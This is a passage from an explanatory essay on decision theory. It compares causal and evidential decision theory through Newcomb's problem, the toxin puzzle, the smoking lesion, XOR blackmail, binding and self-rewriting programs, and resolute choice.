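Unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, the scanner checks her state of mind at midnight and doesn't need to forecast what she will do. If she sincerely intended to drink and changed her mind at breakfast, she would keep the million and stay well. So she has a reason to have the intention and, apparently, no reason to carry it out.

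Kavka's explanation is that an intention is a disposition to act that is based on reasons for acting. The reward gives her a reason to have the intention, but it isn't a feature or consequence of drinking, so it gives her no reason to drink. He compares this with belief, since few people could believe that the moon is made of cheese even if they were offered a million dollars to do so. If intentions were more like orders to oneself, she could give the order at midnight and collect the money. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely but not universally agree that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form the intention just by deciding to. David Gauthier, for example, argues that someone who has formed the intention should drink.

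In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) draws the parallel with Newcomb's problem and holds that in both a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to do it. If so, the player who misses the lawyer can't save herself on Sunday evening by resolving to take one box. Nothing would stop her from breaking the resolution on Friday, and as a CDT agent she knows that she would. Whatever she says, the scan will show that she is going to take both boxes.

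### Extra options and extra willpower

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) explains why the CDT agent's problem is not a lack of willpower. "Binding oneself" might mean having an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a whole plan, or it might mean being able to make a plan and always carry it through. Only the extra option helps an agent who follows CDT. The ability to carry out plans doesn't help, because if CDT recommends every step, she would have taken those steps anyway, and if it forbids one, she stops following CDT when she takes it. More willpower would therefore only make the hitchhiker firmer about keeping the $1,000.

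For Schwarz, someone who has bound herself in the relevant sense no longer makes a decision when the boxes arrive. She has turned her later self into something like an automaton that carries out the plan. He can therefore accept that a rational agent might end up taking one box while denying that she could rationally decide to. A player who signed the lawyer's contract still decides on Friday, but she takes one box because taking both would ruin her. In both cases, the binding makes her leave the $1,000, rather than the fact that leaving it was part of a good plan.

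Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that it doesn't count against CDT that its followers need help of this kind, using cases with no predictor. In one of them, as Meacham tells it, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. Eating the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. One more piece never makes the difference between finitely and infinitely many, so she is better off accepting each piece, whatever she expects to do about the rest. She accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all. If she could bind herself to accept only the first ten pieces, she would get about 0.999 and stay in Eden.

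Eve does just as badly under EDT if she regards her choices as independent of one another. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations, and that this inability is not a defect in their rationality. Meacham generalizes this into the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves, but he rejects the principle. It would excuse many bad results, including the CDT agent's usual failure to get the million in Newcomb's problem, since she would get it if she could bind herself in time. The apple case at least shows that CDT agents aren't the only ones who need to be bound, though its infinitely many offers in two minutes are very different from a single choice between boxes.

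### Rewriting the decision rule

An agent might change the way she makes decisions once and for all, instead of buying a contract for every occasion. People can do this only to a limited extent, but a computer program might do it thoroughly. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) ask what a program that followed CDT would turn itself into if it could rewrite its own code.

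Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between a program and an exact copy of it. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. At time 1 the program may rewrite itself, at time 2 someone copies it, at time 3 each copy may rewrite itself, and at time 4 they play.

If the program rewrites itself at time 1 to cooperate, it causes both players to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. The program would get 2 instead of 1, so CDT recommends the rewrite. If it hasn't rewritten itself by time 3, its goals are still the same, but a rewrite can no longer affect the other copy. Defecting gets it 1 more whatever the other copy does, so CDT recommends leaving the code alone.

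In general, a program that follows CDT at time *t* should rewrite itself to do, from then on, whatever would have been best according to the causal relations at *t*. The new program does well in Newcomblike problems that begin after *t* but still does badly in those that began before. A commenter in an online discussion of *Can you control the past* calls this successor by its usual nickname, "Son-of-CDT", and makes the same criticism.

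The successor would behave rather strangely. Suppose one predictor scans an agent on Sunday, she rewrites her decision rule on Monday, and a second predictor scans her on Tuesday. On Friday she plays Newcomb's problem against each of them, with the same boxes, prizes and 99% accuracy. Under her new rule, she takes both boxes in the first game and one box in the second. On Monday she could still influence the second forecast, so committing to one box in that game raised her expected winnings by $979,000. The first forecast had already been made, so committing to one box in that game would only have cost her $1,000.

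A causal theorist won't find this strange, since the rewrite could affect only one of the forecasts. Soares and Fallenstein think it leaves the agent dangerously exposed, because anyone with her original code can put her into a problem that began before the rewrite.

In their blackmail example, a researcher has a virus that will cost a wealthy AI system and the researcher $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He can predict the system perfectly from its code, and he will release the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay. If the virus is already out, CDT recommends paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If the system can rewrite itself before he obtains its code, CDT recommends becoming a program that refuses, because he will then see that blackmail won't work and won't release the virus.

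In the version that Soares and Fallenstein call *retro blackmail*, the system gets its chance to rewrite itself when the researcher already has its original code but hasn't yet decided whether to attack. He knows about this chance and uses only the original code to predict what the system will do. Following CDT, the system reasons that a rewrite now can't change what he will find in that code. The rewrite gains it nothing if he isn't going to release the virus, and raises its loss from $100 million to $150 million if he is. So the system leaves itself as it is, and the researcher, having predicted this, attacks. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that, if the system is certain that its simulated counterpart will also decline the rewrite, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid having the rewrite forced on it.

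They would prefer the system to reason that the program the researcher is studying will reach the same conclusion it does, so that if it commits to refusing, he will find a program that commits to refusing. But this reasoning credits the rewrite with a benefit that the rewrite doesn't cause, which CDT forbids. Someone who already accepts CDT will therefore think the system is unlucky in what the researcher knows, not mistaken in how it reasons. The case is more troubling for someone who had hoped to ignore the dispute, expecting a CDT agent able to rewrite itself to resolve the matter on its own.

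All of this assumes that the agent knows what kind of predictor she is likely to meet. Schwarz uses a case he calls *Newcomb's Revenge* to object to binding oneself to take one box just in case, without having heard of any approaching game. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon has put the million in the closed box only if it judged that the player would take both boxes in the original problem. Everybody should take both boxes in the Revenge game, but those who have committed themselves to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem will probably find the closed box empty.

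If the demon is also 99% accurate, the commitment costs a player 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $980,000 in the Revenge game, compared with a gain of $979,000 in the original. CDT therefore gives her a reason to commit only if she thinks the original is slightly more likely than the Revenge game. A reader replied to Schwarz that people constantly judge one another's character to decide whom to trust, whereas demons who punish reliability are rare. This seems right about ordinary life, and a causal theorist can agree and recommend becoming more trustworthy, provided the judgements that matter have not yet been made.

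### A disposition as an effect and as a reason

CDT can thus attach a very high value to being disposed to one-box. The diagrams in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) show the source of this value by giving the player's decision rule a separate node from her act. In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from the rule to the act and, through the predictor's method, to the forecast. Switching the rule from two-boxing to one-boxing therefore affects her winnings along both paths and changes their expected value by (2*r* − 1)*B* − *c*, whereas intervening on the act changes only whether she gets *c*.

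A CDT agent can use this diagram. She can believe that her disposition influenced the forecast, calculate what a different disposition would have been worth, and try to acquire it for next time. But under CDT, she evaluates an act by intervening on the act, not on the rule. So even if the other disposition would have been very valuable, that gives her no reason to perform the act it would have produced. Likewise, she would pay nothing to be bound against a habit that merely shares a genetic cause with a disease, because binding herself wouldn't change her genes.

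The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common view on which a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational, and the plan as a whole should not be judged separately. The reason is that an agent directly controls only the choice in front of her. The hitchhiker can't perform "get the ride and then pay" as a single act in the desert. She can speak to the driver now, and in the city she can decide whether to pay. On this view, a plan that she would abandon halfway through is not one of her options.

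The same article suggests a way to soften the dispute over Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can say that a rational person would prepare by cultivating a disposition to one-box, and admit that someone who arrives as a two-boxer may not have prepared as she should. Taking both boxes is still rational for her, since any earlier mistakes are already in the past. This concession doesn't cover a player who first hears of the game after the scan. She had no opportunity to prepare, so a causal theorist can't explain her empty box by saying that she should have prepared better.

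Some causal theorists accept the whole result. Burgess recommends committing to one box before the predictor has its information and taking both boxes afterwards, and he doesn't think the first recommendation casts doubt on the second. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Joyce, in conversation in 2015, also accepted that it can be rational for an agent to be inconsistent over time in this way. They take Arntzenius, and also Soares and Fallenstein, to have shown that CDT advises people to stop using it for future problems, and they object that such a theory is a poor candidate for the correct theory of rational choice. Whether an unbound agent should act as if she were bound is a separate question. To the charge that CDT undermines itself, a causal theorist can reply that a decision rule can have effects just because someone is known to follow it, and that any theory that takes effects into account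 would recommend giving itself up if somebody offered enough money.

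## Evidential decision theory and the smoking lesion

An evidentialist takes one box in Newcomb's problem without needing to be bound. Her rule is to choose the act *a* that maximises

E[V | ACT = *a*, OBS = *x*]

This is the value she should expect after learning her observations *x* and then that she has done *a*. The graph version of CDT replaces ACT = *a* in this formula with do(ACT = *a*). Without the *do*, the agent keeps every correlation she believes exists between her act and the rest of the world, whatever produces it.

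Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its classic form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), where he called the quantity an act's *desirability*. As *Metatickles and Ratificationism* explains, he took conditional probabilities to be ratios, so the probability of an outcome given an act is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the act. Someone who knows how likely she finds each combination of act and outcome, and how much she wants each outcome, can therefore calculate an act's desirability without settling what causes what.

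She can also divide up the possibilities however she likes. CDT's formula works with only one of the two tables for Newcomb's problem, but EDT gives the same answer with either, provided that she weights each column by its probability given the act. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows that she can even do without states, by listing an act's possible outcomes and asking how likely each is if she performs it. This helps when states are hard to find. Suppose she can have £10 for sure, or £20 if a coin lands heads, and nobody will toss the coin if she takes the £10. Without a toss, it is unclear what state "heads" would describe, but she can still value the gamble at 0.5 × £20 = £10. A causal theorist can copy the method using subjunctive probabilities, but must then explain what those probabilities are.

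### Bets on the past and on the laws

Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, has described bets that CDT seems to get badly wrong. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* simplifies one of them. An agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything she does, and that she can't influence the past or the laws. She must raise her arm or keep it down, and her payoff depends on whether *P* is true, where *P* is the proposition that the state of the universe at noon yesterday, together with the actual laws, guarantees that she keeps it down.

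| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | +$1 | −$10 |

If she raises her arm, *P* is false and she loses $1. If she keeps it down, *P* is true and she wins $1. EDT therefore recommends keeping it down. CDT holds *P* fixed, because it concerns only yesterday and the laws of nature. If *p* is her credence in *P*, raising her arm has an expected value of 11*p* − 1 dollars and keeping it down has one of 11*p* − 10, so CDT recommends raising it, which comes out $9 better. But raising her arm is a bet that she keeps it down, so she could be certain of losing when she makes it.

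The payoffs have the same pattern as in Newcomb's problem, with the state of the universe yesterday serving as a perfect predictor. An ordinary predictor could have made a mistake, so a two-boxer can describe how she might have beaten it. But in this bet the winning combination of a raised arm and a true *P* is impossible. Kment thinks that Newcomb's problem counts against EDT, but he agrees with Ahmed about this bet.

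In Ahmed's other case, an agent is highly confident that a proposition *L* states a deterministic law. She can assert *L* or deny it, and she gets 1 for saying something true and 0 otherwise. If her credence in *L* is 0.95 whatever she does, EDT values asserting it at 0.95 and denying it at 0.05. But on the usual account of "what would have happened", CDT never ranks asserting *L* above denying it. That account keeps the past as it was and allows a tiny breach of the laws so that the agent can act differently. Suppose that if she asserted *L*, she would be speaking truly. Then *L* together with the actual past guarantees that she asserts it. If she had denied it with the same past, *L* would have been false, and her denial would have been true. So whenever asserting *L* would get her 1, denying it would too.

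A causal theorist could instead keep the laws fixed and let the past vary slightly. This gets both cases right, but Kment constructs another bet on which it fails. The new bet is on a proposition about what the *actual* state of the universe at noon yesterday guarantees given whatever laws hold. Keeping the laws fixed therefore keeps the proposition's truth value fixed, and the losing bet looks better again. In a newer account, Gallow (2023) tries to allow that neither the laws nor the initial conditions would have been different if the agent had chosen otherwise, but Schwarz isn't convinced that it succeeds.

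### Kment's compromise

Kment accepts that an agent should hold fixed whatever her decision doesn't causally affect, but he applies this more strictly than CDT does. In the arm case, the unaffected facts guarantee that *P* is false if she raises her arm. Imagining that she raises it while *P* stays true therefore means ignoring something she knows she can't change. Under his rule, she should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts.

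If she is certain that those facts determine her act, Kment's rule agrees with EDT, so on his view she should take one box in Newcomb's problem. If she is certain that they leave every option open, the rule agrees with CDT, and she should take both. If she is uncertain, an option's value is a weighted average of the two theories' assessments.

The averaging favours one-boxing more than one might expect. Suppose the player has a credence of 0.5 that unaffected facts determine her choice, and thinks one-boxing and two-boxing equally likely either way. To evaluate one-boxing, she sets aside the 25% of her credence on which the facts guarantee two-boxing. Of the remaining 75%, 25 points belong to cases in which they guarantee one-boxing, so EDT's assessment gets a weight of 1/3 and CDT's gets 2/3. The weights for two-boxing are the same. If the predictor is 99% accurate in the determined cases,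 one-boxing wins by

1/3 × $979,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $325,667

On the same assumptions, she should take one box whenever her credence that her choice is determined exceeds about 0.2%. A two-boxer will find it odd that such a slight doubt about physics should settle the question, when she is certain that she can't affect the box either way. Kment accepts that his theory conflicts with the dominance principle behind two-boxing, but argues that the principle needs restricting.

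Kment's theory can also disagree with Ahmed about the laws, so it isn't just EDT with a causal exception. Suppose the agent thinks it 60% likely that *L* is true and she is determined to deny it, 10% likely that *L* is true and she is determined to assert it, and 30% likely that *L* is false and nothing determines what she says. To evaluate asserting *L*, she must set aside the 60%, which leaves *L* with a probability of 10/40, or 1/4. To evaluate denying it, she sets aside the 10%, and her denial is true with probability 30/90, or 1/3. Since the denial is more likely to be true, Kment's rule tells her to deny *L*, even though she is 70% confident of it and (in his version) her act is no evidence about it either way. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but an evidentialist could reasonably count it against the theory.

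### The smoking lesion

Ahmed's bets are awkward for CDT because it makes agents disregard a correlation that nothing could break. The usual objection to EDT is that it makes agents respect correlations they would do better to ignore. In the standard example, which Brian Skyrms described in 1980, smoking is harmless, but some people have an arterial lesion that makes them love smoking and gives them fatal cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and surviving is worth $1,000,000. She must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion.

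Suppose first that she regards smoking as a sure sign of the lesion, and refraining as a sure sign that she doesn't have it. Conditional on each act, she should expect:

- Refrain: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Smoke: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

EDT tells her to refrain. CDT uses a single credence *c* that she will get cancer, since nothing she does now can change it:

- Refrain: (1 − *c*) × $1,000,000.
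- Smoke: (1 − *c*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Smoking is better by $1,000. These are the figures from Newcomb's problem, and Yudkowsky and Soares, following Gibbard and Harper, show why by renaming the variables:

| Newcomb's problem | The smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Disposition to take one box | No lesion |
| Disposition to take both boxes | Lesion |
| The predictor forecasts one box | No cancer |
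| The predictor forecasts two boxes | Cancer |
| The closed box is full | The agent lives |
| The closed box is empty | The agent dies |
| Take one box | Refrain |
| Take both boxes | Smoke |

EDT uses only the probabilities and payoffs, which are the same in both columns. CDT also uses the causal structure, which matches too, because in each problem an earlier condition influences both the act and the large prize. So a consistent agent apparently has to either take one box and refrain from smoking, or take both boxes and smoke.

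Causal theorists have used this parallel to argue for two-boxing. Giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid a sign of disease looks foolish, and if one-boxing is the same mistake, it is foolish too. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* notes that tobacco companies in the 1950s promoted the theory that a common genetic cause explained the link between smoking and cancer, assuming that people who believed it would keep smoking. If EDT were right, and smoking remained evidence of the bad gene, people who believed in the common cause would have had as much reason to quit as people who thought smoking caused cancer.

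EDT recommends refraining even if smoking is only very weak evidence of the lesion. The lesion raises the chance of cancer by 98 percentage points, so smoking need only raise the agent's credence that she has it by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points. An evidentialist who wants to smoke must therefore show that, given what she already knows, smoking would be practically no evidence that she has the lesion.

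### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells and others argued that smoking gives a self-aware agent no further evidence of the lesion. If the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, someone who feels the craving already has that evidence, and acting on the craving adds nothing to it. Philosophers call this the *tickle defence*, after the noticeable feeling that provides the evidence.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of a population of 1,000 people have the lesion. A craving affects 450 of the 500 people with it and 50 of the 500 without it. Among people with the craving, 80% smoke, and among people without it, 10% do, in each case regardless of whether they have the lesion. The proportions with the lesion are then as follows:

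| | Smokers with the lesion | Non-smokers with the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 365 of 450 (81%) | 135 of 550 (25%) |
| People with the craving | 360 of 400 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| People without the craving | 5 of 50 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |

Smoking is strong evidence of the lesion for an observer who knows nothing else about a person, but not for someone who knows whether she herself has the craving. If she has the craving, her credence in the lesion should be 0.9 whether or not she smokes, and her credence in surviving should be 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108. Under EDT, refraining is then worth $108,000 and smoking $109,000, so she smokes.

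This works only if she knows what she wants and the lesion affects her choice only through things she knows about. Eells therefore defended the broader claim that EDT gives the right advice to an agent who properly monitors her own deliberation, including her beliefs as well as her desires. Philosophers have since modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent repeatedly revises how likely she thinks she is to choose each option, and some have used such models to argue that the defence fails. Huttegger replies in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that, on an adequate understanding of deliberation, introspection can break the correlation between act and state, though he describes his proposal as modest.

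The broader claim leads EDT to recommend taking both boxes. If self-knowledge stops the player's act from being evidence about her earlier disposition, it also stops the act from being evidence about the forecast. The simple version doesn't have this consequence. The player already knows that she wants only money, but people who want only money still disagree about how many boxes to take, so she can't infer the prediction from her desires. An evidentialist who accepts the simple defence and rejects the broader one can smoke and still take one box, because she denies that the two problems have the same probabilities once the agent has taken account of what she knows about herself.

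### Jeffrey's ratification

Jeffrey's own remedy, in the 1983 edition of his book, separates deciding on an act from carrying it out. The agent supposes that she has made a final decision and, on that supposition, compares the news value of carrying it out with that of doing something else. An act is *ratifiable* if it has the highest news value when she supposes that she has decided on it, and Jeffrey advised her to choose a ratifiable act.

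Suppose the lesion affects what people do only by affecting what they decide. Then the decision carries all the evidence about the lesion, and the performance adds none:

| What she supposes she has decided | Value of refraining | Value of smoking |
|---|---|---|
| To refrain | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| To smoke | $10,000 | $11,000 |

If she has decided to refrain, she probably doesn't have the lesion, and smoking anyway would be $1,000 better, so refraining isn't ratifiable. If she has decided to smoke, she probably has the lesion, but smoking is still $1,000 better, so smoking is the only ratifiable act. After the renaming, the same figures make two-boxing the only ratifiable act in Newcomb's problem. Ratification thus removes the objection to EDT by making it agree with CDT in both cases.

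To make the comparison, the agent has to imagine deciding on one act and performing another, as she might through a slip. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses Bas van Fraassen's case of two prisoners who think alike, face the Prisoner's Dilemma, and may each slip in carrying out their choices. If their slips also tend to match, a prisoner who has decided to confess should still regard her own silence as evidence of her partner's. Her act then gives her evidence beyond what her decision gave, so ratification no longer guarantees the causal answer.

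### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want to drop the case

In the smoking lesion problem, the agent is told that smoking is worth $1,000 to her, but the lesion is what makes people love smoking. If she knew her own tastes, she would know a great deal about whether she had the lesion. Eells objected in 1984 that a full statement of the problem requires people to choose while unsure of their own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and in their version they have to give the agent one of two sets of preferences without letting her know which she has.

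Yudkowsky and Soares also think the problem gives an evidentialist misleading statistics. If everybody around her followed EDT and believed the figures, nobody would smoke, with or without the lesion, so smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. For her figures to be accurate, she would have to live among people who decide differently from her, and not know it. She would then be using people whose acts have different causes to judge whether her own smoking is evidence of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, even though their own theory recommends smoking and the case would otherwise give them an easy argument against EDT.

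They still think the case points to a real fault in EDT, which they illustrate with a choice between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make the agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1 when offered this choice. Then if she takes the $100, a ray has probably hit her, and she should expect $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so EDT recommends the $1. Because she follows this advice, she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her, and her belief turns out to be accurate.

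An evidentialist might answer that the agent is choosing what to decide, not which way her hand moves. Deciding on the $100 and then taking it would not be evidence of a ray. But this reply requires her to give some credence to deciding on the $100. Wolfgang Spohn pointed out in 1977 that EDT assigns no value to an act that the agent is certain she won't perform, because the formula would then divide by zero. If she is certain that she will take the $1, she therefore can't compare its evidential value with that of the $100.

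### Two offers from the same lawyer

We can also compare the smoking lesion with Newcomb's problem by asking how much a CDT agent would pay to be bound. Suppose a lawyer offers her two contracts. One would force her to take one box and takes effect before the predictor makes its forecast. The other would force her not to smoke and takes effect before any cancer spreads. Like the contract she could sign on Sunday, the first is worth $979,000 to her. The second is worth −$1,000, because it would deprive her of smoking without changing whether she has the lesion.

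Yudkowsky and Soares credit Burgess with the contrast and Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) with the argument based on it. They infer that the two problems, despite their matching tables, must differ in a way that matters to the decision. If so, the fact that refraining from smoking is foolish doesn't show that one-boxing is foolish. Yudkowsky's theory, a forerunner of FDT, recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and gives the same answer as causal decision theory in problems like the smoking lesion.

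A causal theorist can explain the difference in causal terms, since the first contract influences the forecast and the second doesn't influence the lesion. If the lawyer arrived after the scan, she would refuse both contracts for the same reason. Taking one box on Friday is like signing after the scan, so in her view the parallel between the *acts* still holds. Burgess himself analyses Newcomb's problem as a common-cause problem, the same category as the smoking lesion.

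The test does show, more narrowly, that an agent can commit to one-boxing early enough for it to help in Newcomb's problem, but can't do the same in the lesion problem, because the lesion comes before any commitment she could make. A CDT agent's earlier and later preferences therefore conflict about the boxes but agree about smoking. To conclude that she should one-box, Yudkowsky and Soares also need the claim that an agent who hasn't committed herself should still make the choice she would earlier have wanted to commit to.

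### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case, XOR blackmail, that raises the objection to EDT without assuming that the agent is ignorant of her own desires. ("XOR" means "exactly one of the two".) A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A blackmailer who never lies and can predict her perfectly finds out whether the rumour is true. He then writes to ask for $1,000, explaining that he has sent the letter only because exactly one of these is true: the house has no termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. Should she pay?

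Since the letter has arrived, paying would show that the house has no termites, and refusing would show that it does. EDT recommends paying, because paying would then mean losing $1,000 and refusing would mean losing $1,000,000. CDT recommends refusing, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. FDT also recommends refusing, but for a different reason.

Here is what happens to each kind of homeowner:

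| | She would pay if the letter came | She would refuse if the letter came |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | The letter comes and she loses $1,000 | No letter comes and she loses nothing |
| Termites | No letter comes and she loses $1,000,000 | The letter comes and she loses $1,000,000 |

Being willing to pay doesn't protect a house from termites. If 1% of houses have termites, people who would pay lose an average of $10,990, of which $990 (0.99 × $1,000) goes to the blackmailer and $10,000 (0.01 × $1,000,000) is termite damage. People who would refuse lose only the $10,000 in damage.

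The tickle defence doesn't help here, because the homeowner's desires are no evidence about termites, even if she knows them all perfectly. Her act is evidence because the blackmailer chose when to write based on both her response and the state of the house. Ratification doesn't help either. Even if she has decided to refuse, paying after all would show that the house is sound, so only paying is ratifiable. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, she can keep her money under EDT only if she is so certain she won't pay that the theory can't evaluate paying. They cite James Joyce's 2007 point that a theory can't be considered the right theory of choice if it gives good results only when somebody else has worked out the best act and convinced the agent that she will perform it.

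An evidentialist can point out that, among people who receive the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. She may think she should compare herself with these people because she received the letter too. But before the post arrives, she would favour refusing, which is then the better policy by $990. Signing a contract to refuse would not be evidence of termites, so EDT would have her pay up to $990 to be bound by one. Once she opens the letter, she would pay far more to be released.

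### Paying not to look

The same reversal occurs when the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. EDT recommends taking one box when the player can't see whether the million is there, but taking both when she can, because her choice is then no longer evidence about what the box contains.

Yudkowsky and Soares note that an evidentialist would therefore pay for a blindfold, just as she would pay the predictor not to reveal what is in a closed box. If the predictor forecasts what she will actually take, and is 99% accurate whether or not she wears the blindfold, she should pay up to $979,000 for it, as much as the CDT agent would pay the lawyer on Sunday. If the predictor instead forecasts what she *would* do on seeing two full boxes, the blindfold is useless, because it doesn't change what she would do in that case.

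It is sometimes sensible to want to stay ignorant. A hostage may be safer if she hasn't seen her kidnapper's face, because he will treat her differently if she has. The blindfold is strange because an evidentialist would buy it even after the money was in place, when nobody was going to respond to what she saw. She would take the purchase as evidence that the box was full. A CDT agent would never pay for the blindfold, because she would take both boxes with or without it.

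So EDT agents can also gain from precommitment, but they have longer to arrange it. A CDT agent must bind herself before the predictor gathers its information. An EDT agent facing transparent boxes would still value a contract on Friday morning, when the money is already in place, until she looks inside.

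## Choosing policies instead of acts, from resolute choice to updateless decision theory

CDT and EDT agents would pay the lawyer because they see that a plan is good but foresee that they will abandon it. Some philosophers think this shows that such agents evaluate the wrong thing. If leaving the $1,000 is part of the best plan, an agent who knows this should be able to leave it without help.

The same trouble can arise without a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that serves someone badly even though each choice seems well suited to her concerns. Eve had such a problem with the apple. A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards, predicting what she will do at each later step and adopting only plans that she expects to finish. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, including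 steps she would reject if she considered them on their own.

### Plans that the later self can accept

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed resolute choice in a 1990 book. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he writes that under the standard theory of rational choice, a rule is only a "maxim" for choosing. He thinks people can also treat a rule as a real constraint on what they choose, and that those who can't must settle for a second-best outcome.

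McClennen thinks a rational agent should stick to a plan only if she can defend it both when she makes it and when she has to act on it (*McClennen on Resolute Choice*). Her defence is that coordinating with her later self saves resources she values at both times. The lawyer's fee would be one such resource.

McClennen therefore evaluates a whole plan twice, first using the agent's beliefs when she plans and then using her beliefs when she acts. The hitchhiker's plan is to promise the fare and pay it. In the desert, this plan is far better than planning to keep the money. In the city, she is alive and $1,000 poorer, which is still far better than she could have expected if she couldn't keep to a plan. The plan seems to pass both tests, so she should pay.

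A causal theorist will reply that in the city she can do better still by keeping both her life and the money. To answer, a defender of resolute choice has to explain why that comparison is the wrong one to make.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, uses a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later. Both would gain by harvesting together. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour, so once he has received help, returning it would only make him worse off. If he decides by looking only at the effects of each act, he won't return it. The neighbour knows this, so he doesn't help, and they each harvest alone.

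Gauthier's remedy is to assess ways of deliberating. A way of deliberating affects someone's life through both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. The farmer can't give one if he knows he will later find good reason to break it.

Gauthier considers an objector who agrees that the farmer should become someone who returns help, but thinks that returning it would still be irrational. The objector says that a disposition to act irrationally can be useful, just as a false belief can. Gauthier rejects the comparison. Beliefs have truth as a standard, which doesn't depend on how people form them. He sees no reason to suppose that particular actions have a similar standard, independent of which way of deliberating best serves the agent's aim. A causal theorist thinks the goodness of an act's effects is such a standard. Gauthier can show that deciding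 by this standard makes the farmer's life go worse, but the objector has already granted that.

Even so, Gauthier doesn't want people to honour every assurance. His test is whether the agent now expects to do better by honouring the assurance than if she had never given it. A promise to meet a friend tomorrow fails this test if the agent forgot that she needs the time to prepare for her own important interview. An offer of $100 for something the owner would have sold for $50 passes if the buyer values it at $100, because she is no worse off than if she had made no offer.

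The hitchhiker's promise easily passes Gauthier's test, because the driver would have left her in the desert without it. Gauthier also recommends drinking the toxin, because getting a million dollars and a day's illness is better than getting neither.

This test applies only to someone who has committed herself. If the hitchhiker lied and the driver misread her, keeping the money is compatible with everything she has intentionally done, so the test gives her no reason to pay. If a player first hears about the game while looking at two full boxes, the test also gives her no reason to leave the $1,000.

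### When a commitment turns out badly

Threats are harder for Gauthier than assurances. In another of his examples, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane. The second farmer proposes to stop contributing, expecting the first to do all the work. The first threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair if that happens. Suppose that sharing the work costs him $1,000, doing it alone costs $2,000, and a ruined lane costs $3,000. If the threat has a 90% chance of working, his expected cost is

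0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $3,000 = $1,200

which is $800 less than if he simply gave in. But if the threat fails, carrying it out leaves him $1,000 worse off than if he had never made it. By Gauthier's test, he shouldn't carry it out. He can foresee this, so he can't sincerely make the threat either.

Gauthier had previously defended the opposite answer, that if it was rational to make a threat, and circumstances were as the agent had foreseen, it was rational to carry it out. He gave this up because when a threat fails, the agent learns that making it wasn't her best course, though she had believed it was.

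Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, describes a man who makes himself disposed to ignore threats because he reasonably expects this to be best for him. Another man then demands a coconut from him and threatens to blow them both up if he refuses. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational, even for someone who knew that it would kill him.

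The revision has a drawback, which Gauthier shows with another pair of farmers. If neither helps the other, the first gets 5 and the second gets 9. If they help each other, the second gets 10, while the first has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0. The first can therefore expect 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 from mutual help, which is more than 5, and so would like to promise help unconditionally.

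If he is unlucky, though, keeping the promise will leave him with 0 instead of 5, so by Gauthier's test he should break it. The most he can sincerely promise is to return the help if he is lucky. This is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to his neighbour, who would rather have 9, so they harvest separately.

Gauthier also applies his test to general policies of making promises or threats. This lets an agent carry out a threat that has failed, if she has gained more from the policy on other occasions than she loses by carrying it out. But she can't sincerely make what he calls an apocalyptic threat, because she would lose more if it failed than the whole policy could ever gain her. He concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent's choices will look best from every point in time.

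### What the agent would have bound herself to do

Meacham gives priority to a single standpoint, the agent's initial one. He defines a *comprehensive strategy* as a rule that gives an act for every decision problem, so it is a policy that covers the agent's whole life. Its "cohesive expected utility" is

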